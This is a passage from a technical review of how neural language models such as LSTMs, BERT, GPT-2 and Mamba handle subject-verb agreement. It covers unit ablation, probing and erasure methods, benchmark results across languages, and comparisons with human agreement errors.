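| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| Wikipedia sentences from 2016 | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Switching off unit 776 lowers accuracy only when the subject is plural, and switching off unit 988 lowers it only when the subject is singular. No other unit, when switched off, consistently brought accuracy on the hard sentences down to around chance. The LSTM also still gets "The boys greet" right with either unit switched off, so it is unlikely that switching off a unit simply disrupts the network in general.

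The doubts about probes do not apply to this result, because the two units were found without a classifier. However, removing unit 988 had little effect on agreement accuracy in the Wikipedia sentences, so those sentences alone would have been misleading. The unit's role became clear only in sentences where a plural noun follows a singular subject.

Researchers have since run similar experiments on much larger models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) switched off the top 1% of units for each of the 67 BLiMP constructions in seven large language models. It reports that different kinds of agreement rely on the same units, though the drop in accuracy varied from model to model.

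### How the gates store and release number

Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units hold on to a number while other nouns go by. At each word, an LSTM unit updates its memory cell c and its hidden activation h as follows:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

Here c̃ₜ is a candidate for the cell's new content, and the gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content the cell keeps, with 1 keeping all of it. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's content the unit passes on. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues describe for unit 988 in "The boy near the cars greets".

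| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

At "boy" the unit clears its old content and stores a negative value, which stands for a singular subject. It keeps this value at "cars", which would have replaced it if the input gate had been open. At the last word before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−0.9) = −0.72. Its connections to singular verb forms have negative weights, so this negative value raises their probability. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

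The measured gates followed this pattern, except that the input gate did not close completely on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

The two units are not needed in short sentences because the LSTM also stores number elsewhere. To study this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's state at the subject, leaving out the two units, and applied it to later words. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. In "the boy near the cars", the classifier still identified the subject's number through the second "the". At "cars", it almost always predicted the opposite number.

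Other units simply encode the number of the last noun. The researchers found ten such units in the second layer, and switching off all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than switching off random sets of ten did.

These ten units may also explain why the probes of Giulianelli and colleagues fell below chance after an attractor, since those probes used the whole layer. Lakretz and colleagues observed that units 776 and 988 almost always held the right number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb form. The units that track the number of the last noun may have outweighed them. If so, the correct number was in the network's state and affected its output, but too weakly to determine the verb form.

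### The unit that tracks the subject phrase

The gates of the two number units have to open and close at the right words, so something must signal where the subject phrase begins and ends. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure, which they measured by depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth reaches 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

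Depth tends to increase with a word's position in the sentence, so they chose their 4,033 test words to remove this relation. A linear model then predicted depth from the LSTM's activations, accounting for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). A small group of units had especially large weights in this model.

A network may not use nesting depth even if a probe can read it from the network's states. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the depth from the networks' states, but on the harder versions of the task, erasing the directions that encoded it did not lower accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points.

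Lakretz and colleagues therefore switched off their whole group of depth units at once. In four of five tests, this reduced accuracy on sentences with a noun between subject and verb significantly more than switching off random groups of the same size did. The fifth test just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

The activation of one of these units, unit 1150, consistently stayed positive from the subject to its verb and then dropped sharply. This happened even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them, so the drop was not just a response to the next verb.

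Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average of the incoming connections, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 below. While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the number units to keep their stored number and block input from new nouns. When it turns negative after the verb, they push the number units to discard that number and accept a new one.

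Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has to some extent learned a rule about sentence structure, and that shortcuts based on word order cannot fully explain its success. The 2016 number-prediction network had similar units, but Linzen and colleagues did not switch them off.

The evidence is weaker for unit 1150 than for the two number units. Switching off 1150 alone did not bring accuracy on the hard sentences down to chance, so other units may share its role. The claim that it controls the gates rests on its activity and connection weights, and the researchers did not test this by cutting those connections. Most of their templates put the subject first and a short phrase after it, and they left agreement across relative clauses out of the ablation tests.

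### Erasing what a probe finds

Researchers can also remove a property from the whole state of a network instead of switching off units. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, first train a linear probe for the property. If v is the probe's weights, they replace each state h with

h′ = h − ((v · h)/(v · v))v.

This removes everything the probe could use, because v · h′ is always 0. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so they train a new one on the altered states and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common answer. If the network then predicts words worse, it was probably using the property. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

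"Amnesic Probing" tested whether BERT uses the information that a probe can find in its hidden states. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Erasing this information from the final layer barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before and 94.2% after). BERT could see the words it had to predict in this test, but when they were hidden, the erasure still lowered accuracy by less than one point. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

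This method can damage much more than its target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the original method took 779 steps, and BERT's word accuracy fell to 8.7%. But 779 random steps lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used this property.

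Removing only one direction per category lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT therefore uses grammatical relations, but most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

Erasure and ablation can also miss information that a network uses. Ablating units 776 and 988 has almost no effect on "The boys greet" because other units carry the number in that sentence. Elazar and colleagues note that their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and that later layers can sometimes recover the erased information.

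Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased number from BERT and tested it on the 2016 Wikipedia sentences. Erasing number at the subject harmed agreement only up to the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, and erasing it at the verb's position harmed agreement only in the last few. So BERT passes the number from the subject to the verb somewhere in the layers in between.

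They used the original erasure method, but they had a good check for unintended damage. Erasing the directions for verb number at the subject did no harm, and neither did erasing the directions for noun number at the verb. BERT therefore encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and the erasure did not simply disable the model.

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) reports that changing BERT's linear encoding of number changes its accuracy on verb forms in predictable ways. Hao concludes that this encoding determines the verb form rather than just influences it, a stronger claim than the nudging experiment supports for the LSTM.

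## Attention-based models on the same tests

In the first experiment to compare transformers with LSTMs, the LSTMs did better when the subject was far from the verb, even though a transformer can look directly at the subject instead of carrying its number in a running memory.

### An attention-only network against an LSTM

Tran and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the 2016 Wikipedia data, some for number prediction and others as language models. They tried different numbers of layers and units for both architectures, and either two or four attention heads for the transformer. A head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel, so different heads can give weight to different words.

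The LSTM was more accurate with both kinds of training. Its lead was small overall but grew with the distance between subject and verb (up to 16 words) and with the number of attractors (one to four). Tran and colleagues plotted these results as curves without printing the values. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) gives exact figures for the same data, using likelihood comparison. The paper sets its own transformers against the best previously published LSTM, which came from another research group.

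| Attractors | LSTM | Transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 97.2% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% |

In these figures, the LSTM's lead over the ordinary transformer shrinks as the number of attractors grows. The transformer made almost four times as many errors as the LSTM on sentences with no attractor, the same number with four, and fewer with five. Its deficit is largest on the easiest sentences, so trouble finding the subject can't explain it. The small 2016 language model also made most of its errors on these sentences, and better training corrected them.

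The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly to the vectors of all words. This makes it recurrent in depth, but it does not process the sentence word by word. It matched the LSTM on easy sentences and beat it on sentences with two or more attractors, so a model can do well on agreement without word-by-word processing.

Tran and colleagues suggested that having to compress everything it has read into one vector forces an LSTM to learn the structure of the input. They also looked at the transformer's attention weights on sentences where it predicted the verb's number correctly. Some heads in the upper layers often gave their largest weight to the subject, but did so less often the further away the subject was.

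Their first draft, from March 2018, used fixed settings, and the transformer predicted text better than the LSTM (a perplexity of 71.4 against 75.2) but did worse at agreement. After the search over settings, the LSTM still did better at agreement and also had the lower perplexity (67.1 against 69.1), so the comparison clearly depended on tuning.

*Why Self-Attention?* (2018) traces the gap to the number of attention heads. In its experiments with translation systems, transformers and recurrent networks were about equally accurate on long-distance agreement. When the researchers used the same settings and small training set as Tran and colleagues, they got a similar gap, and a transformer with two heads did clearly worse than the recurrent network. They rejected the inference that recurrent networks are superior.

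One attention head can be enough when a model only has to learn agreement. Sharma and colleagues trained a two-layer, single-head transformer on template sentences, and it chose the right grammatical number in 99.2 to 99.4% of cases with zero to three attractors. But the subject always came before the attractors in these templates, so agreeing with the first noun would have worked as well. The heads in a language model also have to support every other kind of prediction, which may be why extra heads helped on real text.

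The amount of training text seems to matter more than the architecture. Warstadt and colleagues found that an LSTM and Transformer-XL, each trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, had similar overall scores on BLiMP. GPT-2, also a transformer, scored highest and was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text. The models were ready-made and differed in several ways, so Warstadt and colleagues offer the amount of text only as a likely explanation.

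### BERT and the hidden verb

BERT learned by filling gaps using the words on both sides, so predicting a verb from only the words before it would be an unfamiliar task. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave BERT the whole sentence with only the verb hidden, as in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", and compared its scores for "is" and "are".

This looks like a comparison at the verb, but mathematically it is closer to a comparison of whole sentences. Let c be the words before the verb and r the words after it. The probability of a verb form v in the gap is P(c, v, r)/P(c, r), and the denominator is the same for both forms. Therefore

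P(v₊ | c, r) / P(v₋ | c, r) = P(S₊) / P(S₋),

where S₊ and S₋ are the complete sentences with the right and wrong forms. The words after the verb can help or mislead the model, just as they can when it scores whole sentences.

Goldberg excluded items testing "is" or "are" from the 2016 and 2018 sentences taken from real text, because the noun after the verb can reveal the number, as in "The keys are gifts". BERT can fill a gap only with a single unit of its vocabulary, which "swims" and "admires" are not, so Goldberg also excluded the 23,368 of the 152,300 template pairs that tested those verbs.

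On the 2016 sentences, both sizes of BERT were right 96 or 97% of the time, whether a sentence had one attractor or four. The LSTMs of that period became steadily less accurate as attractors were added. On the nonce set, the smaller BERT scored 83% and the larger one 80%, against 74.1% for Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. Goldberg's nonce set has 383 pairs, more than the 369 nonce sentences of the 2018 experiment, so it probably includes some of the original sentences, which could have raised BERT's scores by as much as two points.

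The next table gives results on Marvin and Linzen's templates, beside the scores that they reported for their LSTM and for people.

| Construction | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | 2018 LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | 83% | 86% | 99% | 93% |
| Two verbs, long | 98% | 97% | 61% | 82% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
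| Across a subject relative clause | 84% | 85% | 56% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | 89% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause, no "that" | 79% | 82% | 71% | 79% |

Goldberg had expected an attention-based network to do worse than LSTMs because it represents word order only by adding a position marker to each word. The results changed his mind, but he warned that the scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. BERT was trained on more text, including books, and was tested slightly differently. Most importantly, it could use the words after the verb. In "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", the final word shows that the relative clause is over and that the gap belongs to the main clause. A left-to-right model has to infer this from the words before the gap.

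Other words can also reveal the number directly. *Does BERT agree?* (2019), which extended the hidden-word test to many languages, points out that when a French noun is hidden, its determiner still shows whether the noun is singular or plural. BERT handled agreement well in that study, but did slightly worse as distance and the number of distracting nouns increased.

*Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019) uses scores for BERT and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, from a different version of the template test. On that version, the two transformers did no better than LSTMs in seven of the ten agreement constructions, despite being trained on much more text. The paper notes that Goldberg got much better results by giving BERT the words on both sides of the verb.

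Transformers can do well using only the words before the verb, though. When Newman and colleagues ran the template test with its original verbs, the left-to-right GPT-2 was right on 97% of pairs with a subject relative clause between subject and verb, compared with 84% and 85% for the two versions of BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports that models with two-sided context tend to do better on BLiMP, which covers much more than agreement. It also finds that scores generally rise with model size and the amount of training text.

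### Rare verbs and new pairs

A model could get a high score by memorizing which verb forms go with which subjects. Checking this requires the training text, and the books that BERT was trained on are no longer publicly available. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, therefore trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia alone. This let them count how often each subject and verb occurred together, then change those counts and train again.

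They considered three kinds of learner. One that followed the rule perfectly would get every pair right, however rare the words. One that stored only word combinations could not handle new pairs. A third would apply the rule correctly but sometimes misjudge whether a word is singular or plural, especially if the word is rare.

The first test set had 23,298 of the 2016 Wikipedia sentences. For the second, Wei and colleagues inserted 200 nouns and 336 verbs into 56 sentence frames in which only the subject showed which verb form was right. With singular and plural versions, this gave about 7.5 million nonce sentences. The table gives separate error rates for subject-verb pairs that did and did not occur together in training.

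| Method | Wikipedia, seen pairs | Wikipedia, unseen pairs | Nonce, seen pairs | Nonce, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more frequent verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pick the form seen more often with this subject | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

BERT did slightly worse on unseen subject-verb pairs, but far better than either kind of memorisation would allow. On nonce sentences, where meaning gave no help, the difference between seen and unseen pairs was only two points. Each noun and verb had appeared separately in BERT's training data, and what it learned about their grammatical number carried over to new combinations.

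The frequency of the verb forms made a much larger difference. When the correct form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the wrong one, BERT's error rate on nonce sentences was 2.2%. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5%, worse than guessing. "Combat", for example, is also a noun and occurs 102 times as often as "combats".

Verb forms that are common overall also tend to be common relative to the same verb's other form, so Wei and colleagues ran experiments to separate the two effects. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back a controlled number and trained a new model for each condition. In the first series, each verb appeared equally often in the singular and the plural, from once to 10,000 times per form, and errors fell steadily as the count rose. In the second, they kept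 one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other form from 1 to 10,000. The more common the other form became, the more often BERT wrongly chose it.

They then trained two probes to find the source of the errors. The first used BERT's state at the hidden verb to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or plural form. The second used BERT's state for a verb, with the subject hidden, to predict the verb's own number. They tested both probes on words that were not in the probes' training data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising.

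With balanced verbs, the second probe made fewer errors the more often BERT had seen the verb, while the first probe's accuracy stayed about the same. The two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. This fits the third kind of learner, which has learned the rule but sometimes misclassifies a rare verb. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a verb was singular or plural, although a single sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" would in principle be enough.

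Unbalanced verbs did not fit this account. As one form of a verb became more common than the other, BERT chose it more often, but the probe's accuracy on the other form did not change. So BERT still chose the common form even when its states contained the information needed to reject it. Wei and colleagues say that the preference for common forms may override a rule that BERT has learned, or that BERT may not represent the rule at all.

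This evidence suggests that a general rule of agreement and knowledge about specific words both shape the choice of verb. It also shows why the original templates, with their few common verbs, gave higher scores than the larger verb list of Newman and colleagues. The experiment is less informative about how BERT finds the subject, because a correct answer from the first probe requires both finding the subject and knowing its number, which the experiment did not separate. Michaelov and Arnett followed these effects through the training of left-to-right transformers. They are more doubtful of a general rule and suggest that the models may rely on specific patterns or surface cues.

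### Agreement pairs in 101 languages

In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built agreement tests for 101 languages, with 128,321 minimal pairs covering number, person and gender. Their program finds sentences with a subject and an agreeing verb in Universal Dependencies, a large collection of treebanks. It then makes the ungrammatical version by replacing the verb with another of its forms from UniMorph, a database of word forms.

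The swap is an error only if the language requires agreement. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and usually does. The program therefore estimates from the treebanks, separately for each word order,

P(verb has value x | subject has value x),

where x might be "plural". For Dutch subjects that come before the verb, this is 98.9% for the plural. For Turkish it is 16.1%, so the benchmark leaves out Turkish plurals. It discards a condition if the probability is significantly below 90% and keeps it if the evidence is uncertain.

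Each condition has at most 100 pairs. Sampling favours rare combinations of words, distances and attractors, so that easy sentences do not far outnumber hard ones. The researchers compared the probabilities of whole sentences because the verb can come before its subject in many languages.

They tested 42 large language models, all transformers trained on several languages, and Goldfish, a set of small transformers that each learned one language from at most one gigabyte of text. The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Rare" languages are the 60% with the least text on the web, "common" ones are the 10% with the most, and the rest are in between.

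| Model | Parameters | Rare | In between | Common | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 72.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 85.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 82.7 |
| Goldfish | 125 million | 88.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 93.8 |

The Goldfish models cover only 70 of the 101 languages, so their averages are not comparable with the rest of the table. On those 70 languages, Gemma 3 scored 93.2% and Llama 3 92.6%, slightly below the much smaller Goldfish models. Goldfish did significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 39 of the 70 languages and significantly worse in 7. A transformer can therefore learn most agreement from a modest amount of text in one language. The large models do worse than Goldfish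 in languages that make up a tiny part of their training text. Jumelet and colleagues cannot yet say whether the cause is the amount of text, its quality or the need to handle many languages at once.

Larger models did better within each family. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter version in 48 languages and significantly worse in none. Further training to turn a model into a chat assistant made it worse at agreement. For Gemma 3, the average fell from 90.2% to 85.8%.

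As in the English experiments, attractors reduced the margin by which Llama 3, Gemma 3 and the Goldfish models favoured the grammatical sentence. Distance between subject and verb did not reduce it after controlling for attractors and other factors, which is consistent with attention giving a model direct access to every earlier word. The margin was also smaller when the correct verb form was split into more tokens than the wrong one, so a language's low score may come partly from how the model splits its words.

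A score near 99% in English does not show which rule a model follows, because the average includes many sentences without attractors. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use the English pairs only as a rough check, noting that there are few of them and that word frequencies and familiar word combinations can affect the result. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark fairly simple because small models do well on it.

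Results on another kind of grammar support that judgment. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like "ever" that need a negation or a similar context. In Greek, six models averaged 98.6% on the agreement pairs and 87.5% on polarity items. In Icelandic, they averaged 86.4% and 66.7%, though there were only 47 polarity pairs.

### Newer recurrent models

Recurrent networks returned in the 2020s in forms such as RWKV and Mamba. Mamba, like an LSTM, updates a hidden state with each new word and filters what enters it. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) likens this filter to an LSTM's gates. The paper compares how well RWKV, Mamba and transformers predict how people process language, which is a different question from whether they choose the right verb.

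Few researchers have compared the newer recurrent models with transformers on agreement, and there is no large comparison in English like those of 2018. One small case study, *Mamba-3 vs Transformer vs Hybrid*, tests them in Bangla, where verbs agree with their subjects in person and politeness instead of number. It compares Mamba-3, a transformer, and a hybrid that uses attention in 2 of its 15 layers, with each model trained five times.

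Mamba-3 and the hybrid predicted text better than the transformer in all five runs. The transformer became less accurate at agreement in every run as the subject moved further from the verb. The hybrid also became less accurate, but Mamba-3 did not, which resembles what Tran and colleagues found for the LSTM. However, most of the differences in agreement accuracy between the architectures were not statistically significant, and Mamba-3's results varied much more from run to run than the transformer's.

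*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a study of agreement errors, leaves out LSTMs because it is unclear whether comparing them with recent large transformers would be meaningful. Any such comparison would have to match the amount of training text, as Tran and colleagues did. BERT and GPT-2 were trained on more text than the LSTMs they are compared with above.

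## Nested clauses: models and people on the same sentences

A network can get a sentence with one attractor right by storing a single number, or simply by following the first noun. Neither is enough when one clause stands in the middle of another, which linguists call centre-embedding. It puts one subject-verb pair inside another. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) give a short and a long example in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*:

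- Short: The **keys** that the *man holds* **are** …
- Long: The **keys** that the *man* near the cabinet *holds* **are** …

In both sentences, "are" agrees with the plural noun "keys" and "holds" agrees with the singular noun "man". After "cabinet", a network must remember whether each subject is singular or plural and use this information in reverse order, starting with the later subject. This is Chomsky's argument about nested dependencies with m = 2, so the network must distinguish four combinations of singular and plural.

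Two positional rules could still handle the short sentence if the inner verb agreed with the nearest noun and the outer verb with the first noun. They fail on the long sentence, "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", because the subject of "holds" is "man", which is neither the first noun nor the nearest one. Those two nouns, "keys" and "cabinets", are both plural, so agreeing with either would give the wrong form, "hold".

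### An LSTM and 61 students

In the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, very few units can keep a subject's number when other nouns follow it. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) reasoned that these units can track only one subject at a time. While they hold the outer subject's number, other units have to store the inner subject's, and those switch to the number of each new noun. That should be enough for "the man holds" but not for "the man near the cabinets holds", where "cabinets" would switch them to plural.

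They used the Italian version of the LSTM, which handles nested clauses better than the English one. They also trained 19 more networks from different random starting weights to check that the reliance on so few units was not accidental. In all 20, switching off three or fewer of the 1,300 units reduced accuracy to chance when a singular noun followed a plural subject.

The experiment compared nested sentences with successive ones, in which the first verb comes before the second subject. The examples below are translations.

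| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves … |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows … |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids … |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids … |

The LSTM made almost no errors on the successive sentences. On the nested ones, it did better than chance on the outer verb. When the two subjects differed in number, it made many errors on the inner verb. It stayed above chance on the short sentences but fell below chance on the long ones, where it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject.

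Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 Italian psychology students on the same constructions. The students saw one word every half second and reported whether the sentence contained an error. As in the LSTM, a difference in number between the two subjects raised errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer subject is always further from its verb. But the three extra words in the long sentences did not significantly increase this effect in people. The students did only marginally better than chance on the inner verb of the long sentences (p = 0.028).

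The LSTM chose between two verb forms after reading only the words before the verb, whereas the students judged whether sentences were correct, and their error rate was the share of agreement violations they missed. A student who leaned towards answering "incorrect" would miss few violations even without keeping track of number, and up to two thirds of the sentences contained some kind of violation. The chance level for people may therefore not be 50%, which matters when the margin is this small.

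Lakretz and colleagues reject the explanation that the LSTM had too little training text, since its 80 million words are more than a child hears in the first three years. They suggest that the LSTM and people may differ only in degree. The LSTM can handle one long dependency but fails on two, while people can handle two and would probably fail on three.

### Three extra words

The 2022 experiment tested whether transformers do better, using four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of RoBERTa, and two Italian transformers, with the English LSTM for comparison.

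On the short sentences, GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb. Its largest version was also nearly perfect on the outer verb, where the smaller versions had error rates of at most 20%. The LSTM had an error rate above 20% on the outer verb in every condition.

The long sentences add only three words, such as "near the cabinet", to the short ones. Every size of GPT-2 had near-perfect accuracy on the inner verb in the short sentences, but fell below chance in the long ones when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". RoBERTa and the LSTM fell below chance in that condition and also when the nouns were singular, plural and singular. GPT-2 and the LSTM stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though its subject is further away.

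GPT-2 gets "the man holds" right inside a nested clause, and it was right on 96% of Marvin and Linzen's pairs with a single prepositional phrase between subject and verb. It makes errors when a prepositional phrase separates the subject and verb of a nested clause.

An overall bias towards plural verbs may explain why GPT-2 failed in one condition but not in the same condition with singular and plural swapped. The English models made more errors on singular subjects, and the failed condition requires the singular "holds". The Italian LSTM was biased towards the singular. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards the unmarked verb form, which is the plural in English and the singular in Italian. The Italian transformers were no use for testing this because they fell below chance even on the outer verb of the short sentences, probably from too little training.

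### Instructions, practice and prompts

Unlike the models, the students began each of their two sessions with 40 practice sentences, and they learned after every answer whether they were right. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen objected that people in such experiments receive instructions and training, while the models have to continue a strange sentence with no preparation.

Lampinen tested two versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, on nested sentences of varying complexity. He put two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. These examples are only part of the model's input, so they do not change its weights.

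Lappin compares the models' results with people's but doesn't give percentages. With two examples in the prompt, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all of the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen notes that even the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions given to people.

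He also looked again at the human data. According to Millière, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after the practice session. Some of the students' success on long sentences may therefore come from what they learned over 540 sentences with feedback.

Testing a model on a sentence alone measures what it predicts by default, as it would in ordinary text. Testing it with a prompt measures what it can do when the context shows what kind of sentence to expect. Experiments with people usually measure something closer to the second, so a fair comparison with a practised student could either give the model examples or count only people's first few answers.

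A model might pick up a shallow pattern from the examples in its prompt. If the examples all had the same frame, "make the inner verb agree with the second noun" would work as well as the hierarchical rule. Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, so its success is not due to the prompt alone. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that context matters. Michaelov and Arnett cite Lampinen's paper for the opposite point, that even models as large as Chinchilla often fail on harder grammatical tasks.

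The people in Lampinen's reanalysis had lost track of the subject and scored near chance, while GPT-2 scored below chance because it consistently made the verb agree with the wrong nouns. Instructions and practice explain why people improve, but not why a model given neither favours the wrong answer.

Lappin links the success of large models to a 2025 argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen. They argue that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because the models have perfect access to everything earlier in the text, whereas human memory fades as sentences get longer and more complex.

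### Where people and models make errors

If a model processes sentences as people do, it should make errors on the same sentences. Psycholinguists have studied human errors like "The key to the cabinets are" for decades under the name of agreement attraction. One of their findings, from Kathryn Bock and J. Cooper Cutting in 1992, concerns pairs like these:

- The demo tape from the popular rock singers …
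- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers …

People made somewhat fewer errors when the attractor was inside a relative clause, as in "that promoted the rock singers". The usual explanation is that the extra structure around the clause keeps the nouns inside it from interfering with agreement.

Linzen and Leonard (2018) compared people and LSTMs on these sentences in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They asked 384 people to choose between "is" and "are" under varying time pressure, and trained LSTMs on number prediction. Both people and LSTMs made more errors when there was an attractor, and more when a plural attractor followed a singular subject than the other way round. But the LSTMs did much worse with relative clauses, with error rates of up to 30% for networks with 50 units and 24% for those with 1,000. People again did slightly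 better with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases.

A follow-up study tested people and LSTMs on sentences with subjects like "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". People's error rates depended only on whether "worms" was singular or plural. A plural "trees" alone did not affect the LSTMs, but they made more errors when both nouns were plural. Their error rate more than doubled when the relative clause came last, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms".

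Linzen and Leonard trace this to the LSTMs treating relative clauses as short. They tested sentence beginnings such as "The lion that the tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb has to agree with "tigers", which is right beside it. Yet the longer the clause was, the more often the LSTMs made the verb agree with "lion", as if the clause were already over. This shortcut would also push a model towards the wrong noun in the long nested sentences, although these LSTMs learned to predict a verb's number, not the next word.

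Arehalli and Linzen ran a broader comparison with language models. They estimated how often a model would produce the wrong verb form, rather than counting which form was more probable. Their error rate is one minus the model-weighted score of Newman and colleagues, with "be" as the only verb. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.04 after "The keys to the cabinet", its error rate is 40%. This measure is closer to an experiment in which people complete sentences and sometimes choose the wrong verb.

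| Finding in people | LSTM language models | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | Same | Same |
| Attractors in prepositional phrases cause more errors than those in relative clauses | No difference | No difference |
| After "The threat to the president of the company", making "president" plural causes more errors than making "company" plural | Opposite | Same |
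| Plural verbs are more common after "the boy or the girls" than after "the boys or the girl" | Same, but weaker | Same, but weaker |

In Bock and Cutting's experiment, the first one simulated, people made errors less than 15% of the time even in the hardest condition. The LSTMs' error rates were often above 50% when there was an attractor, while GPT-2's were between 1.2% and 7.7%. GPT-2 was therefore at least as accurate as people, but it did not reproduce all of their error patterns.

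The LSTMs' errors also depended on the training text. Networks trained on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* made more errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases, while those trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia showed no difference. Training the LSTMs to predict grammatical categories as well as words made their errors more human-like only in some cases.

Meaning affects people and models in partly different ways. People produce more plural verbs after "The gang on the motorcycles" than after "The gang near the motorcycles", because the first suggests a motorcycle for each member. The LSTMs showed no significant difference. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, found that people and BERT both made more errors on nonce sentences than on meaningful ones. Across nine constructions, BERT's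 accuracy accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. But losing the meaning reduced BERT's accuracy more than people's when there was an attractor, and reduced people's more inside an object relative clause, where the subject is right next to the verb.

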